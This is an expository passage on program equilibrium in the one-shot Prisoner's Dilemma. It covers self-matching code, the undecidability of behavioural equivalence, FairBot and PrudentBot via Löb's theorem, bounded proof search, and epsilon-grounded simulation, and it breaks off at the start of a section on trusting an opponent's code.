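All the strategies and contracts so far recognise a partner by its exact text, so a change that does nothing when the program runs can still end cooperation. Take the self-matching program from the earlier string example and call it $S$:

```
t = "t = @; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D"; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D
```

Suppose that `//` starts a comment, which the computer ignores, and that Player 2 adds a version number as a comment to the template before filling it. The result is $V$:

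```
t = "t = @; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D // v2"; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D // v2
```

Two copies of $V$ cooperate, as two copies of $S$ do. But if Player 1 submits $S$ and Player 2 submits $V$, the texts differ, so both programs defect.

Player 2 does even worse by adding the comment only at the end of the finished text of $S$. The resulting program, $W$, still stores the old template, so it rebuilds the text of $S$ without the comment and cooperates with $S$, but $S$ defects against $W$. Two copies of $W$ defect against each other because neither has the text of $S$. The row player's payoff comes first.

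| | $S$ | $V$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| $V$ | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| $W$ | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Renaming the variable in the template or translating the program into another language breaks the match in the same way. According to Van der Hoek and colleagues, Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces is enough to make a player of a different "type".

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium between exact copies fragile and thinks players are unlikely to reach it in practice. For example, suppose the template has ten places where an author may type an extra space, and each author decides at random. This gives 1,024 possible programs, so the two authors write the same one with probability 1/1,024. Each expects a payoff of about 1.002, barely more than from mutual defection.

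The proof that two copies of $S$ are a program equilibrium still holds, because it assumes that each player knows what text the other will submit. The fragility matters when players write their programs separately and agree only on the idea, but players who can exchange a file beforehand lose little from it.

### What exact comparison gets right

Van der Hoek and colleagues grant that comparing texts takes little computation, has a clear meaning and is easy to implement. A program compares the two texts symbol by symbol and stops at the first difference or at the end. The comparison therefore always halts, even if the opponent's program would run forever.

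A near-copy also can't exploit $S$. If $S$ tolerated a one-letter difference, an opponent could submit a copy with the last `C` changed to `D`. That program defects against everybody and would get 5 against the tolerant $S$.

A looser comparison is safe if it tolerates only differences that don't matter. Nakayama defines a kinship-recognizing program, which cooperates with its kin as well as with exact copies. The author chooses what counts as kin, but the choice must divide all programs into separate families, and a program must always be able to decide whether two programs belong to the same family. For example, if `squash` deletes every space from a text, the following program ignores spacing:

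```
t = "t = @; if squash(opponent) == squash(fill(t, t)) then C else D"; if squash(opponent) == squash(fill(t, t)) then C else D
```

Programs that differ only in the extra spaces between words now reduce to the same text, so they cooperate with one another. But the rule covers only the differences its author thought of, and this program still defects against a version of itself written in another language. Nakayama also proves that whenever a kinship-recognizing program exists, so does another program that sacrifices itself, much as $W$ does when it plays $S$.

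### Why a program can't test for equal behaviour

Howard considered a more philosophical objection to exact copies, that two players with the same program are effectively the same individual and so aren't really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek and colleagues think he is right to raise it, and they want programs to respond to the opponent's behaviour rather than its text.

The obvious replacement for "cooperate if the opponent's text matches mine" is "cooperate if the opponent's behaviour matches mine". Two programs are equivalent if they return the same action against every opponent. As Van der Hoek and colleagues note, no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

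To see why, let $m$ be any computer program that needs no input, and let $B$ be a player that runs $m$ for as many steps as the opponent's text has symbols. $B$ defects if $m$ has stopped by then and cooperates otherwise.

If $m$ never stops, $B$ cooperates with every opponent. If $m$ stops after 1,000 steps, $B$ defects against every opponent whose text has at least 1,000 symbols. So $B$ is equivalent to "always cooperate" exactly when $m$ never stops. A procedure that recognised every program equivalent to "always cooperate" would also recognise every program that never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Restricting the game to programs that always stop doesn't help, because $B$ always stops.

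Even a single case can be very hard. Suppose $m$ searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Deciding whether $B$ always cooperates then requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

Equivalence also differs somewhat from what a player wants to know, which is whether the opponent will cooperate. Two programs can compute different functions and both be cooperative. $S$ and $W$ are equivalent, because both cooperate only with the text of $S$. But $S$ and $V$ are not, because $S$ cooperates with $S$ and $V$ doesn't. A program that cooperated with everything equivalent to $S$ would therefore accept $W$, the botched copy, and reject $V$, which differs from $S$ only by a comment in its template.

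### Conditions on actions

Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore let a strategy depend on what the opponent does against it. To keep this manageable, they replace programs with finite decision trees. Each node of a tree names an action, and each fork has a condition called a guard. The player takes one branch if the guard is true and the other if it is false.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has one fork, with C on one branch and D on the other, so the guard is the whole strategy. A guard can refer to any player's past, present or future actions, including those of the player using it. In the repeated game, the guard "the other player cooperated in the previous round", together with an opening move, gives tit for tat.

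Rewording a guard without changing its meaning doesn't change which outcomes are coherent. If Player 1 cooperates exactly when Player 2 does, mutual cooperation is coherent whether Player 2's guard is "Player 1 cooperates" or "it is not the case that Player 1 doesn't cooperate", since both actions agree with the guards. A player with either guard never cooperates alone in a coherent outcome, so it is as safe from exploitation as $S$.

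The drawback is that mutual defection is coherent too. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition that rules out such ambiguity. We draw an arrow from one decision to another whenever the second depends on the first. If the arrows never form a cycle, there is exactly one coherent outcome, and we can find it by starting with the decisions that depend on no others and following the arrows.

Tit for tat meets this condition because each decision depends only on the previous round. For example, if Player 1 opens with C and Player 2 with D, Player 1 cooperates in the odd rounds and Player 2 in the even ones.

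In a single round, however, the condition rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Without a cycle, at least one player's action doesn't depend on the other's. If that player cooperates, the other gains by defecting.

A guard that refers to the player's own action can remove the ambiguity despite a cycle. Suppose Player 1 cooperates exactly when Player 2 does, and Player 2's guard is "Player 1 cooperates or I defect". Mutual defection is no longer coherent, because it would make Player 2's guard true and so require Player 2 to cooperate. Only mutual cooperation remains. But if Player 1 switches to unconditional defection, no outcome is coherent, because Player 2 would have to cooperate exactly when it defects.

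No other guard avoids both problems. A player is certain to defect against an unconditional defector only if the guard is false whenever the other player defects, and certain to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator only if it is true whenever the other player cooperates. Only the guard "the other player cooperates" meets both conditions, and when both players use it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent outcomes. In a single round, conditions on actions therefore remove the dependence on wording but bring back the ambiguity of the price-matching promises.

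Larger groups can produce less obvious outcomes. Suppose five people vote, and each uses one of two rules, voting yes exactly when everybody does or exactly when a majority does. If three use the "everybody" rule and two use the "majority" rule, all five vote the same way in every coherent outcome. If three use the "majority" rule instead, there is also a coherent outcome in which those three vote yes and the other two vote no.

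Checking whether a proposed outcome is coherent is fast, but Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. The proof turns a logical formula into a game:

1. Each variable in the formula becomes a player who may act or do nothing, with a guard that allows either. Acting stands for "true" and doing nothing for "false".
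2. One more player has a rule to do nothing exactly when the formula is false and this same player acts.
3. If the formula is false, the extra player can't follow the rule, because acting requires doing nothing and doing nothing requires acting. If the formula is true, the extra player simply acts.

A coherent outcome therefore exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. This hardly matters with two players and one round, where there are only four outcomes to check, but 30 players with two actions each have more than a billion possible outcomes.

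### Can a definable contract test for equivalence?

Definable contracts don't have to be computable, so Turing's result doesn't prevent them from testing for equivalence. In their 2009 working paper, Peters and Szentes present this as an advantage over Turing machines. A self-matching machine, they point out, defects against a machine that computes the same function but has a different description, as $S$ does against $W$. They propose a contract that depends on the function instead:

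$$c_1([c_2]) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } c_2^* \Leftrightarrow c_2,\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_2^*$ is a given contract, and the double arrow means that the two contracts represent the same function. Peters and Szentes call this contract "obviously definable", but it isn't.

The claim holds for any one opponent, which is why it looks obvious. Given the formulas of two particular contracts, we can write the arithmetic formula "for every input and every action, the first formula is true exactly when the second is". But $c_1$ receives only a code number, and its formula has to give the right answer for every code number it might receive.

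Suppose $c_2^*$ is "always cooperate", and suppose some formula $E(n)$ is true exactly when $n$ is the code number of a contract equivalent to it. We could then write this template:

$$h_x(n) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } E\big([\langle x\rangle(x)]\big),\\ C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As with the self-matching strategy, we fill the template with its own code number, $k = [h_x]$. Then $\langle k\rangle(k)$ is the finished contract $h_k$, so $h_k$ tests itself and ignores its opponent. $h_k$ always defects if it is equivalent to "always cooperate", and always cooperates otherwise.

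If $h_k$ is equivalent to "always cooperate", it always defects, so it isn't equivalent. If it isn't equivalent, it always cooperates, so it is equivalent. Both cases are contradictory, so the formula $E$ can't exist.

The same contradiction arises for any other choice of $c_2^*$ if we let $h_x$ do the opposite of $c_2^*$ when the test succeeds and the same as $c_2^*$ when it fails.

The logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth leads to the same conclusion. For any sentence of arithmetic, there is a contract that always cooperates if the sentence is true and always defects if it is false. A formula that picked out exactly the contracts equivalent to "always cooperate" would therefore separate the true sentences from the false ones, which Tarski proved impossible.

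The mistake doesn't affect Peters and Szentes's results about which outcomes contracts can support, because the contracts used there compare code numbers. But it removes most of the advantage they claim for their contracts over Turing machines on this point.

Part of the advantage remains if the opponents are ordinary programs. Arithmetic can describe each step of a computation, so it can express that a program always halts and returns the same actions as a given program. A definable contract can therefore cooperate with exactly the programs equivalent to the given one, which no program can do. But this contract is not a program, because if it were, $h_k$ would be one too and the contradiction would arise again. The contract therefore defects against its own copy.

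Another remedy is to require a proof that the two contracts are equivalent. A proof is a finite text, so it has a code number, and a machine can check it line by line. Arithmetic can therefore express "there is a proof from these axioms that the two contracts always prescribe the same action", and a contract that cooperates on this condition is definable. As long as the axioms are true, it never cooperates with a contract that represents a different function.

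A contract that requires a proof of equivalence rejects some contracts that represent the same function. Suppose we replace $E$ in the template with "there is a proof that this contract is equivalent to 'always cooperate'". If such a proof existed, the finished contract would always defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. True axioms can't prove a false conclusion, so there is no such proof. The finished contract therefore always cooperates, but a contract that requires a proof of this defects against it.

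A program can apply the same test if it considers only proofs up to a fixed length. It then always halts, but it rejects equivalent programs whose shortest proof of equivalence is longer than the limit.

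## FairBot: cooperating on a proof or a simulation

A proof that two contracts are equivalent covers how they act against every possible opponent. A player only needs to know how the opponent acts against them. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program that looks for a proof of exactly this. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. (The paper is another version of the work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues that gave CliqueBot its name.)

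The proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If strategies are formulas of arithmetic, then "this strategy cooperates when it receives that code number" is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

FairBot has to mention its own code number, since the question is how the opponent acts against FairBot. It does this with the same substitution as the self-matching strategy. The template is

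$$f_x(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if PA proves that } \langle n\rangle \text{ returns } C \text{ on the input } [\langle x\rangle(x)],\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The author fills $x$ with the template's own code number, so $[\langle x\rangle(x)]$ is the code number of the finished FairBot. The self-matching strategy compares its own code number with the opponent's. FairBot instead gives its own code number to the opponent's strategy as input, and uses the opponent's number only to look up that strategy.

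With strings, suppose `proves_C(p, q)` is true if PA proves that program `p` returns C when its input is `q`. FairBot is then the earlier self-matching program with a different test:

```
t = "t = @; if proves_C(opponent, fill(t, t)) then C else D"; if proves_C(opponent, fill(t, t)) then C else D
```

If no proof exists, a search through all possible proofs never ends, so FairBot in this form never reaches the "else" and is not a program in the ordinary sense. It is still a definable contract, because arithmetic can express that a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues also write each agent as a formula that has one free variable, for the opponent's code number, and is true when the agent cooperates.

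When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Such a proof seems to require a proof that the first one cooperates, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they did for the price-matching promises. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

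### Löb's theorem

Let $\Box P$ stand for the sentence "PA proves $P$", which arithmetic can express as "some number is the code number of a proof of $P$". Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{If PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

According to the theorem, PA proves $\Box P \to P$ only for sentences $P$ that it also proves, even though we believe that whatever PA proves is true. For example, if $P$ is the false sentence $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to "PA never proves $0 = 1$", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove $0 = 1$. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

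The proof of Löb's theorem uses the substitution once more. We fill the template "if PA proves $\langle x\rangle(x)$, then $P$" with its own code number and get a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $L$. Since $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$, there is also a proof of $\Box L \to P$.
2. PA can check any given proof line by line. If there is a proof of $L$, there is therefore also a proof of $\Box L$.
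3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of $P$. So $\Box L$ implies $\Box P$.
4. By assumption, $\Box P$ implies $P$. So $\Box L$ implies $P$.
5. That is equivalent to $L$, so PA has now proved $L$.
6. PA can check this proof too, so it proves $\Box L$. By step 4, it proves $P$.

### Two FairBots cooperate

Suppose Player 1 submits $F_1$ and Player 2 submits $F_2$, two FairBots that were written separately and have different texts. Let $A$ be the sentence "$F_1$ cooperates with $F_2$" and $B$ the sentence "$F_2$ cooperates with $F_1$".

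| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box B \to A$ | $F_1$ cooperates if there is a proof that $F_2$ does |
| 2 | $\Box A \to B$ | $F_2$ cooperates if there is a proof that $F_1$ does |
| 3 | $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$ | A proof of both sentences gives a proof of each |
| 4 | $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$ | Steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | $A \wedge B$ | Löb's theorem |

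PA therefore proves both $A$ and $B$. Each FairBot has the proof it needs, both cooperate and each player gets 3.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so they can differ in comments, variable names or programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots can also use different axioms, as long as both sets include a common core that can carry out the argument. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

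Löb's theorem also removes the ambiguity that arises when players condition on each other's actions. If each player cooperates exactly when the other *provably* does, both could defect only if there were no proof of cooperation, but step 5 provides one.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Duclaux and colleagues analyse CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D throughout the argument above shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

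If FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this result, previously an open problem, for a proof system whose axioms treat the two actions alike. Exchanging C and D turns any proof in this system into another proof of the same length, and turns the sentence that FairBot tries to prove into the one that CupodBot tries to prove. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that it cooperates, so the proof would be false. Both searches must therefore fail, so each program takes its default action, and FairBot can't prove that CupodBot cooperates even though it does.

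Intuitions about such programs are unreliable. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and claimed that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everybody if it can search long enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" sentence, because an implication with a false condition is true. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem one exists.

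### Strategies that demand provable equivalence

Löb's theorem also shows what happens when a strategy requires proof that its opponent is equivalent to itself. The argument below is an original derivation, not a published result.

Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two such strategies with different texts. Each obtains its own text by the usual substitution. $E_1$ cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent and $E_1$ return the same action on every input, and otherwise defects. $E_2$ follows the same rule with itself in place of $E_1$. Let $Q$ be the sentence "$E_1$ and $E_2$ return the same action on every input".

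1. Suppose PA proves $Q$, and let $n$ be the code number of any opponent.
2. If $E_1$ cooperates with $n$, there is a proof that $n$'s strategy is equivalent to $E_1$. Joining it to the proof of $Q$ gives a proof that $n$'s strategy is equivalent to $E_2$, so $E_2$ cooperates with $n$ too.
3. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that $E_1$ cooperates whenever $E_2$ does. So the two return the same action on every input, which is $Q$.
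4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves $\Box Q \to Q$. By Löb's theorem, it proves $Q$.

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are therefore provably equivalent, and they cooperate. Separately written versions of such a strategy accept the same opponents, unlike separately written versions of the self-matching strategies $S$ and $V$.

An opponent can't exploit $E_1$ either, because any strategy that $E_1$ accepts treats $E_1$ as $E_1$ treats its own copy, and so cooperates. But $E_1$ still defects against FairBot. The two aren't equivalent, because FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and $E_1$ doesn't. $E_1$ ignores differences in wording but requires its opponent to treat every third party as $E_1$ does, whereas FairBot only requires the opponent to cooperate with FairBot.

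### FairBot against other opponents

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. As long as PA proves only true sentences, the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot never gets 0. For the same reason, two FairBots are a program equilibrium. A player gets 5 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so no deviation gives more than 3.

This protection depends on the axioms being true. For example, a program that cooperates if PA proves $0 = 1$ and otherwise defects will always defect, assuming PA is consistent. But a FairBot that used the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" would prove that this program cooperates, so it would cooperate and get 0.

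FairBot defects against the unconditional defector, which Barasz and colleagues call DefectBot, because the sentence it must prove in order to cooperate is false. FairBot's text doesn't match that of the self-matching strategy $S$, so when the two play each other, both defect and each gets 1. PA easily proves that the unconditional cooperator, CooperateBot, cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 3, although defecting would have given it 5.

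### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a waste, so they add a second test. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's second test because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets a payoff of 5. The first test keeps PrudentBot as safe from exploitation as FairBot.

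PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 has an extra axiom that rules this out, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes the second test, and PA can prove that it does. Each program must also find a proof that the other cooperates, and the five-step argument shows that both do. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove this in the same way, so two PrudentBots cooperate too.

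PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms for its second test because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that would amount to PA proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy. A programmer can also use systems stronger than PA+1 for the second test, each of which adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that this lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

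They also prove that agents of this type must refer to some third party, such as DefectBot. Suppose an agent's action depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action towards that agent. If the agent and FairBot cooperate with each other, FairBot must have a proof that the agent cooperates. This proof can be checked in PA, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

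### Limiting the length of the proof

As with the test for provable equivalence, we can make FairBot always halt by limiting the length of the proofs it considers. FairBot$_k$ cooperates if there is a proof of at most $k$ symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and $k = 100$, there are more than $10^{130}$ texts to check, too many to search by brute force. Duclaux and colleagues work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

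Löb's theorem doesn't obviously apply when proofs are limited to $k$ symbols. The proof that two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate might need more than $k$ symbols, and raising $k$ changes both programs and therefore the sentence they have to prove. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this by adapting Löb's theorem to agents with limited memory and processing speed.

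His solution is to treat the limit as a free variable. Let $P[k]$ be the formula "two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate". Unlike the $x$ in a template, $k$ stays unfilled through most of the proof, so one argument of fixed length covers every limit. Filling in a limit at the end adds little to the proof's length, because a number $k$ has only about $\log_2 k$ binary digits, or 20 for a limit of one million.

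In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the bounded theorem applies to any formula $P[k]$ whose only free variable is $k$. Suppose the proof system proves the following for some number $k_1$:

$$\text{for every } k > k_1, \text{ if } P[k] \text{ has a proof of at most } k \text{ symbols, then } P[k].$$

Then there is a number $k_2$ such that $P[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols for every $k > k_2$.

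Two copies of FairBot$_k$ meet the condition, because if a short enough proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate. They therefore cooperate once $k$ is large enough.

The theorem also requires the proof system to be reasonably efficient. Critch assumed that the system can express every computable function, write a number $k$ in about $\log k$ symbols and abbreviate long expressions. His most demanding assumption concerns how PA checks proofs. If a sentence has a proof of $\ell$ symbols, the system must be able to prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof must be proportional to $\ell$.

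Duclaux and colleagues prove the theorem for a specific system based on PA without assuming any of this. They don't use abbreviations, and they replace the last assumption with a weaker fact, that the length of the checking proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in $\ell$. This is enough because the argument only checks proofs whose length is some power of $\log k$, and any power of $\log k$ is below $k$ once $k is large enough. However, $k$ may have to be very large. For example, $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ doesn't stay below $k$ until $k$ is several times $10^{32}$. This calculation only shows how weak the guarantee is, and the true threshold could be far lower.

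They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The fact about checking proofs took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines. Such care is somewhat justified, because the published proof of Critch's theorem had a gap. According to Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap while auditing a list of open problems, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine lists the size of the required $k$ as an open problem, and suggests starting by recording the smallest $k$ at which two explicit programs cooperate when using a weak proof system.

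Limiting proof length is harder for PrudentBot, because its second test requires a proof that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a simple program to show that such a proof can be longer than the search's own limit. The program searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects against its own copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols.

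FairBot$_k$ passes PrudentBot's second test only if there is a proof that FairBot$_k$'s search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. A proof of at most $k$ symbols would mean that the system can prove, in about $k$ symbols, that it has no contradiction of about that length. Logicians don't know whether it can. The version with unlimited proofs avoids this problem by using PA+1, but a bounded program can only allow longer proofs. If PrudentBot uses the same limit $k$ for both tests, Duclaux and colleagues can prove only that its behavior depends on the answer to this question about proof lengths. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot$_k$ and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise they all defect.

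### Running the opponent's program

A program can also learn what its opponent does by running it. The obvious version, which runs the opponent against itself and copies the action, never halts against its own copy. Oesterheld fixes this in *Robust program equilibrium* by adding a small probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating outright. The ε-grounded FairBot does the following:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates.
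2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own text as the input and returns the same action.

Suppose both players submit this program and ε is 0.1. Player 1's program will probably start by running Player 2's, which will probably run Player 1's again, and so on. Each run has a 0.1 probability of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. Every earlier run then copies that cooperation. The chain ends with probability 1, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

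If $N$ is the expected number of runs in the chain, including the first, then $N = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)N$, so $N = 1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $N$ is 10. The probability that the chain has more than 50 runs is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to the opening move, and the opponent's action in the simulation corresponds to its move in the previous round.

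A program that runs its opponent needs no proofs, but its random cooperation lowers its payoff against DefectBot. DefectBot gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is $1 + 4\varepsilon$, while the ε-grounded FairBot's is $1 - \varepsilon$. With ε = 0.1, these are 1.4 and 0.9. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations.

If ε is too large, deviating pays. Suppose Player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Player 2 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability $p$. Player 2's program has the same input whether Player 1's program is running it or it is playing the actual game, so $p$ is the same in both cases. Player 1 therefore cooperates with probability

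$$q = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p.$$

The random draws in the simulation and in the actual game are independent. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Player 2's expected payoff is

$$\begin{aligned} U(p) &= 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q)\\ &= 1 + 4q - p - pq\\ &= -(1-\varepsilon)p^2 + (3-5\varepsilon)p + 1 + 4\varepsilon. \end{aligned}$$

Certain cooperation gives $U(1) = 3$. The graph of $U$ is a parabola that opens downwards, so $p = 1$ is the best choice if and only if $U$ is not already falling there. The slope at $p = 1$ is

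$$-2(1-\varepsilon) + 3 - 5\varepsilon = 1 - 3\varepsilon,$$

which is at least 0 when $\varepsilon \le 1/3$. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for every ε above 0 and up to 1/3.

Just above this bound, the profitable deviations are random ones. With ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates with probability 5/6 has an expected payoff of about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating, while a program that always defects has an expected payoff of only 2.6.

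The bound depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5. The squared term then disappears and $U(p) = 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)p$, so cooperating is best for ε up to 2/3. The two players may choose different values of ε, and the programs still halt as long as one value is positive.

### Simulating more than one opponent

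With three players, each run that doesn't cooperate outright has to run two other programs. Cooper and colleagues point out that each run then starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so the number of runs tends to grow instead of dying out.

Let $s$ be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it cooperates outright or if both of the runs it starts halt, so $s = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)s^2$. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, the relevant solution is $s = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a run would halt one time in nine.

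In some games a program can avoid this by simulating one randomly chosen opponent. That fails in the three-player game from the section on joint deviations, where Players 2 and 3 can defect and Player 1 can take 3 units of payoff from one of them. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's program, which defects. That defection may be unprovoked, or it may be punishment for a defection by Player 3 that Player 2's program found in its own simulation, so Player 1's program can't determine which player to punish.

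Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of rounds already played. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, two rounds have passed. The program reconstructs the first round by running everyone's program on the sequence from 0.04 onward, and the second by running them on the sequence from 0.35 onward. It then uses this history to choose its action for the third round. Every simulation starts further along the sequence than the run that called it, so the process halts.

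In the three-player game, the programs can now cooperate until someone defects and then punish whoever defected first. With ε = 0.1, the count is 0 with probability 0.1. A Player 2 who always defects gets 11 in that case and at most 5 otherwise, so the expected payoff is at most 5.6, compared with 6 from cooperating.

The method halts, but it can be slow. If three such programs run every simulation from scratch, a run with $T$ earlier rounds needs $4^T$ runs in total, counting itself. For five earlier rounds that is 1,024 runs, although only 15 of the simulations are different.

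With shared random numbers, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff. Without them, Cooper and colleagues prove such a result only for games in which each player's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff, which include the three-player game. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't produce the full range of equilibria that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing texts. Exactly which equilibria they can produce is an open question.

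### Which programs cooperate with each other

Oesterheld shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players using FairBot can cooperate without agreeing on whether to use proofs or simulations. If they had to agree on this, FairBot would do little to serve its purpose, which is to let players cooperate without agreeing on a program's text.

When FairBot meets the ε-grounded FairBot, PA proves that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. PA also proves that if FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. PA therefore proves that if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

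A proof in PA can treat the random choice as an input. For example, a program with ε = 1/8 can read a string of random bits and cooperate outright if the first three are 0. The proof then has two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced another program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is a weaker claim than the one FairBot needs to prove. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC's claim follows directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem.

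The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the second test. Oesterheld relaxes this test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, so it passes if θ is at most $1 - \varepsilon$. With ε = 0.1, it passes for any θ up to 0.9.

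With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate. Each such pair is a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3, because no player can then get more than 3 against any of them. None of the four reaches mutual cooperation with the self-matching strategy.

The table gives each row program's action against each column program. The entries apply when the proof-based programs have no limit on proof length and θ is at most $1 - \varepsilon$. In the row and column for $S$, "C" means cooperation with an exact copy. "ε" means the row program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects.

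| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | $S$ (self-matching) | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **$S$ (self-matching)** | D | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot** | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| **CIMCIC** | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot** | D | D | D | C | C | C | C |
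| **ε-grounded FairBot** | C | ε | ε | C | C | C | C |

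## Reading and trusting the other player's code

Code matching, proofs and simulations all start from the opponent's text. A player who relies on any of them makes three assumptions:

- The player's program can read the opponent's code.
- The code it reads is the code that will run.
- The opponent's author can't withdraw the code or override its action afterwards.

Suppose both players submit the self-matching strategy $S$. The table gives the outcome when all three assumptions hold and when each one fails, with Player 1's payoff first.

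| What goes wrong | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C | C | 3, 3 |
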